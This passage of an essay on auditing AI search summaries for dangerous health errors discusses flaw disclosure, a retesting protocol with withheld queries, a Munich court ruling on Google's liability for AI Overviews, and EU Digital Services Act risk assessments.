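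Private notice and a deadline also make sense for AI search summaries, but long secrecy is harder to justify. Few attackers could benefit from knowing that a summary omits the bleeding risk of taking ibuprofen with warfarin. Users have no update to install, so they can protect themselves only if someone warns them. Suppose people send a query 500 times a month and 40% of the summaries omit the risk. If the company does nothing, users will see about 600 more dangerous summaries without a warning during a 90-day wait before publication. Secrecy makes more sense when a fault lets outsiders plant false advice, for example by publishing a web page that the summaries repeat.

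It is also harder to tell whether a company has fixed a summary. A single good answer after the notice is weak evidence, because answers vary between searches and an error may return when the company changes the model or somebody edits a web page.

### A standard report and a promise not to sue

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors to adapt the software model of flaw reporting to AI. Researchers would fill in a standard report with the system's name, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the company policies it violates. For flaws in a system's output, the report should also state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts, which makes the format suitable for search summaries. For example, a report that a warning was missing in 8 of 20 runs is much more useful to the company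 than a screenshot.

Under the proposal, companies would also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Terms of service may forbid automated data collection, which most large audits of AI Overviews rely on. However, the promise would cover only researchers who had followed the company's rules of engagement. If those rules allowed only 100 automated searches a day, or required researchers to stay silent until the company had fixed the fault, an auditor might have to give up either the protection or the audit. The promise also would not bind anyone else, such as a privacy regulator.

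Longpre and Appel also want companies to accept reports about safety, because many existing programmes cover only security. They propose a coordination centre that would pass each report to every affected company, since similar AI systems often share flaws. The centre would also set the waiting period before publication and handle requests to extend it. Until it exists, an auditor who finds a warning missing from a Google summary can try the same query on Bing and notify Microsoft too.

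### A notice that went to the wrong address

A German court case, LG München I (2026), shows how private notice can fail. In January 2026, AI Overviews falsely linked two related publishing companies in Munich to subscription scams. On February 2, the companies' lawyers sent Google a letter and an email. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which they then used. According to the companies, a search on February 10 still brought up a similar overview. Google asked for more information on February 24.

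The overviews later changed, and one warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. Google argued that there was no remaining risk of repetition because the original text no longer appeared. The court disagreed, since Google had given no binding undertaking and couldn't rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again.

Based on this case, auditors should find the official reporting channel before the audit starts, keep proof of when they used it, and test again after the dangerous text disappears.

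### From urgent notice to publication

In a hypothetical audit, an auditor sends Google 1,000 randomly chosen queries about medicines, poisons and household emergencies. Clinicians find a dangerous error in the summaries for 40 queries, or 4% of those sent (95% interval about 2.9% to 5.4%).

1. **Measure before reporting.** For each of the 40 queries, the auditor writes one new wording without checking what it brings up. The software then sends the original and the new wording ten times each. For an answer that could cause death or serious injury, the auditor does this on the day the clinicians flag it, since 20 searches take only minutes.
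2. **Send the notice.** It gives the original query, the full text of the summary, the correct advice with its source, and the number of runs that contained the error. It also describes the wider fault, for example that "summaries about warfarin and common painkillers leave out the bleeding risk". Only the new wording stays secret. If lives are at risk, the auditor also alerts a body that can warn the public, such as a poison control centre.
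3. **Wait for a reply.** The auditor allows 30 days, counted from the day the notice goes through the official channel. The company can ask for longer to repair the wider fault if it turns off the dangerous summaries in the meantime.
4. **Test again.** The auditor sends both wordings ten more times under the same conditions, and clinicians grade the answers without knowing which round they come from.
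5. **Publish.** The auditor reports the original 4% rate, the results of the retest and the company's reply, whether or not the company has fixed anything.

Auditors can keep a query's wording secret without hiding the danger, because they still describe the whole fault to the company. That description gives the company enough information to make a general repair, and the auditors can use the withheld wordings to check whether it did.

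Running each query ten times before notifying the company prevents a false impression of progress. Suppose 500 queries each have a constant 20% chance of producing a dangerous answer. An auditor who runs each query once will find about 100 dangerous answers. If the auditor reports those 100 queries and runs them again a month later, only about 20 will produce a dangerous answer, even if the company has done nothing. The first run selected queries that happened to fail that day, so the auditor needs new runs to measure how often they usually fail.

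These are possible results for the 40 pairs of wordings, as percentages of searches:

| | Reported: summary shown | Reported: dangerous | Withheld: summary shown | Withheld: dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the notice | 90% | 40% | 90% | 32% |
| After: general repair | 90% | 4% | 90% | 4% |
| After: reported queries turned off | 0% | 0% | 90% | 32% |
| After: whole topic turned off | 0% | 0% | 5% | 2% |

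An auditor who retested only the reported queries would see nearly the same improvement in all three outcomes. Turning off summaries for the whole topic at least protects users from the dangerous text.

The published intervals should allow for clustering, since each set of 400 answers comes from only 40 questions. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the withheld wordings is about 21% to 43%, instead of 27% to 37%.

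If it were determined to, Google might still be able to find the withheld queries, because its logs contain every query the auditor sends. The auditor can add wordings not yet used in the audit, but these have no earlier result for comparison. A second retest several months later would also help catch errors that have returned.

### Should auditors publish their queries?

Publishing the full list of queries lets other people repeat the audit, try the queries on another search engine and check that the auditor didn't choose them to embarrass the company. Readers who disagree with a verdict, such as a clinician who thinks an answer needed no warning, can also recalculate the rate without it.

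The main argument against publishing the list of queries is that the company can adjust its system to them, so that its results on those queries no longer represent its results on others. Some queries also contain private details, and a list of searches about suicide methods could itself do harm.

The large audits have mostly been open with their materials. Xu and colleagues released their data and code, and *Does the Citation Matter?* also has public data and code. Hu and colleagues promised to release their dataset, collection software and the codebook their human coders used, but not the smaller set of panel queries.

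This openness makes the audits easy to check but less useful for repeated testing. Most of their queries came from public sources, as did Oumi's trivia questions. Google can get both the questions and the answer keys for HealthBench and SimpleQA. If its scores on these sets rise, an auditor will need new questions to tell whether its answers have improved more generally.

A good compromise is to publish a random half of the queries and withhold the rest until the last retest. In the meantime, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld list, a short code computed from the file. When the auditor releases the list, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has changed the queries.

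### What a reader needs to check the rate

Even without the queries, a careful report can give readers enough information to judge its error rate. *Does the Citation Matter?* is a good example for most of the necessary items:

| What to state | In *Does the Citation Matter?* |
|---|---|
| Sampling frame and exclusions | 5,000 HealthBench conversations, reduced to 3,611 health problems in English |
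| Dates | September 16–18, 2026 |
| Locale and method of collection | US English settings, through the search-data company SerpApi |
| Failed requests | One, after two attempts |
| Trigger rate | 3,481 of 3,610 queries (96.4%) |
| Standard of correctness | 41,180 physician-written criteria, of which 12,218 describe content to avoid |
| Grader validation | 3,000 physician-graded examples for the rubrics and 100 hand-coded statements for grounding |
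| Denominators | 3,474 overviews with usable text, and 3,103 with readable pages for comparing sources |
| Severity | Three risk levels for the questions |

With these details, readers can work out the trigger rate and see why the number of overviews varies between results. They can also see that the pages came through SerpApi, so any fault in that company's collection would affect the audit.

The severity ratings are the least satisfactory part. HealthBench doesn't rate risk, so the researchers sorted its seven themes into three risk groups and classed 720 questions as high-risk. They put questions that lack necessary details in the lowest group, reasoning that a poor answer would often just be generic. But a question about a drug dose that leaves out the patient's age could easily lead to a dangerous answer. A report on dangerous errors should rate the harm each wrong answer could cause,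 whatever the type of question.

The audit report should include the company's full reply and the dates of the notice and the reply. If the company disputes some of the errors, the report should identify them and give the error rate with and without them, so readers can see whether the disagreement changes the conclusion. If the company doesn't reply, the report should say so and not treat its silence as agreement.

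### Harms that leave no record

Someone who follows a bad summary may never report it, so no auditor or company will hear about the harm. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that this lack of records is one of the main dangers. They describe a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. Doctors treated him in hospital for paranoia and hallucinations caused by bromide poisoning, and learned of the chatbot's role only when he was well enough to explain. They couldn't retrieve the conversation, so they never found out exactly what advice he got.

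Ordinary medical advice usually leaves traces, such as a doctor's note in a patient's chart, an adverse-event report about a harmful drug, or a misleading advertisement that regulators can still see. DeVerna and colleagues argue that AI health advice has no equivalent, because outsiders have no record of it, users have no channel for reporting harm, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences.

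The argument is strongest for private chatbot conversations. Search summaries are somewhat easier to study, because anyone can send a query and save the answer. Google also accepts feedback and complaints, but those reports go to the company, and an audit can't reveal which users acted on an answer or what happened to them. The exact text a person saw in a past search may be as impossible to recover as the man's conversation with ChatGPT.

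As their first remedy, DeVerna and colleagues propose a right for users to see their own health interactions with an AI system. For search, this would require the company to store the summary that each person saw. A patient could then show it to a doctor, and an auditor wouldn't have to guess whether a screenshot was real. However, the company would hold more sensitive information, and it is unclear how people who search without logging in could retrieve their records.

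They also recommend collecting and investigating reports of harm, including cases that companies flag internally, as drug regulators do with reports of side effects. Such a system could reveal patterns that no single doctor would notice. These case reports couldn't produce an error rate, but they could help auditors choose which queries to test. They also propose continuing access for independent researchers, across languages and populations.

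Another recommendation is that platforms treat health queries as a separate, higher-stakes category and answer them only from sources that medical bodies have vetted. This would probably prevent errors that come from jokes, advertisements and quack websites, but it would probably be less effective against omissions, since source quality had almost no relationship with accuracy and completeness in the HealthBench audit. Medical societies also publish little about mixing cleaning products or responding to a carbon monoxide alarm, so household safety would need its own list of sources.

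For cases where harm still occurs, DeVerna and colleagues want lawmakers to extend physicians' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. They also want to remove any protection that harmful AI health content has under Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. It is unsettled whether the law covers AI summaries.

### The Munich ruling

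The publishers' complaint led to one of the first court decisions on who is responsible for an AI Overview. On May 28, 2026, the Regional Court of Munich I granted them an interim injunction against Google, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

The overviews appeared for a search that combined the name of the publishers' online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. One began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. Google's system had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. The first linked source was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

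Under earlier German case law, a search engine is generally liable for the pages it lists only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation. LG München I declined to apply this rule to AI Overviews because Google had evaluated and combined the search results in its own words, and had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court therefore treated the overviews as Google's own statements and found that the liability protections in the EU's Digital Services Act didn't apply.

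Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that readers' ability to check a statement doesn't normally free its publisher from liability. It compared an overview to a newspaper headline that makes sense without the article, since many people read no further. It also noted that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

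The decision gives several other reasons for treating overviews differently from links. Google can compare an overview with its source pages, and people don't need overviews to search the web. Under the older rule, victims could also be left without a remedy. They couldn't sue the websites, which had never made the false claim, and they couldn't make Google act unless the violation was obvious.

The court considered whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only when someone complains. It didn't have to decide, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. This is another reason for auditors to keep dated proof of every notice.

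On June 12, Google said it would appeal and called the errors "specific and narrow", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). Another German ruling gives Google some support, though that case arose in a different context. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that in early June a Berlin court treated AI Overviews as another form of search result, for which Google has only limited, indirect liability. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a comparison of the two rulings by the law firm Grünecker, identifies the court as the Regional Court of Berlin II. Whether Google is directly liable for errors in AI Overviews remains unsettled in Germany.

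Even if the Munich ruling survives, it won't automatically help someone injured by medical advice. The publishers relied on a company's right to protect its reputation, and a summary that gives the wrong dose usually doesn't damage anyone's reputation. An injured user would need a different legal basis and would have to prove what the summary said and that it caused the injury. DeVerna and colleagues are right that the court's reasoning could extend to any system that rewrites sources into new statements. But that reasoning would settle only whose statement the advice was, and the missing records would still make the rest difficult to prove.

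### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act also requires very large search engines to manage risks across their whole service. This matters for health because medical advice can be dangerous without being illegal. Article 34 requires companies to assess systemic risks from the design and functioning of their services, including risks to public health, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.

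Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) explains how the company assesses systemic risk. Google wrote 42 statements of possible harm. For each one, it estimated how severe and how likely the harm would be without safeguards, then judged how much risk remained with them in place. It concluded that its measures addressed the highest risks. An external audit could test part of this conclusion, because the dangerous errors it finds are those that got past the safeguards. A measured error rate across many queries would be much stronger evidence of a systemic risk than a single bad answer.

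Google also submitted a separate risk assessment for AI Overviews before launching them in the EU, according to *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA* (Ferrari, 2025). The European Commission was still reviewing the feature's compliance in August 2025. That October, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the effects of automated systems, published a complaint that the details of Google's assessments were "mysterious". Google's general risk report, published in December, does have a section on AI Overviews.

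The Act also requires annual independent audits of very large services, as Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* explains. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report 2025* (2025) lists recommendations on the company's risk assessments and content-reporting mechanisms. These audits examine whether a company has met its legal obligations, so they don't replace tests of the information its summaries give about medicines or poisons.

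The same duties will soon apply to ChatGPT. Schumacher (2026) reports in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that on August 31, 2026, the Commission announced that ChatGPT had passed the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission classed it as a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. That decision would make it hard for a company to argue that the risk rules for search engines don't cover answers written by a language model.
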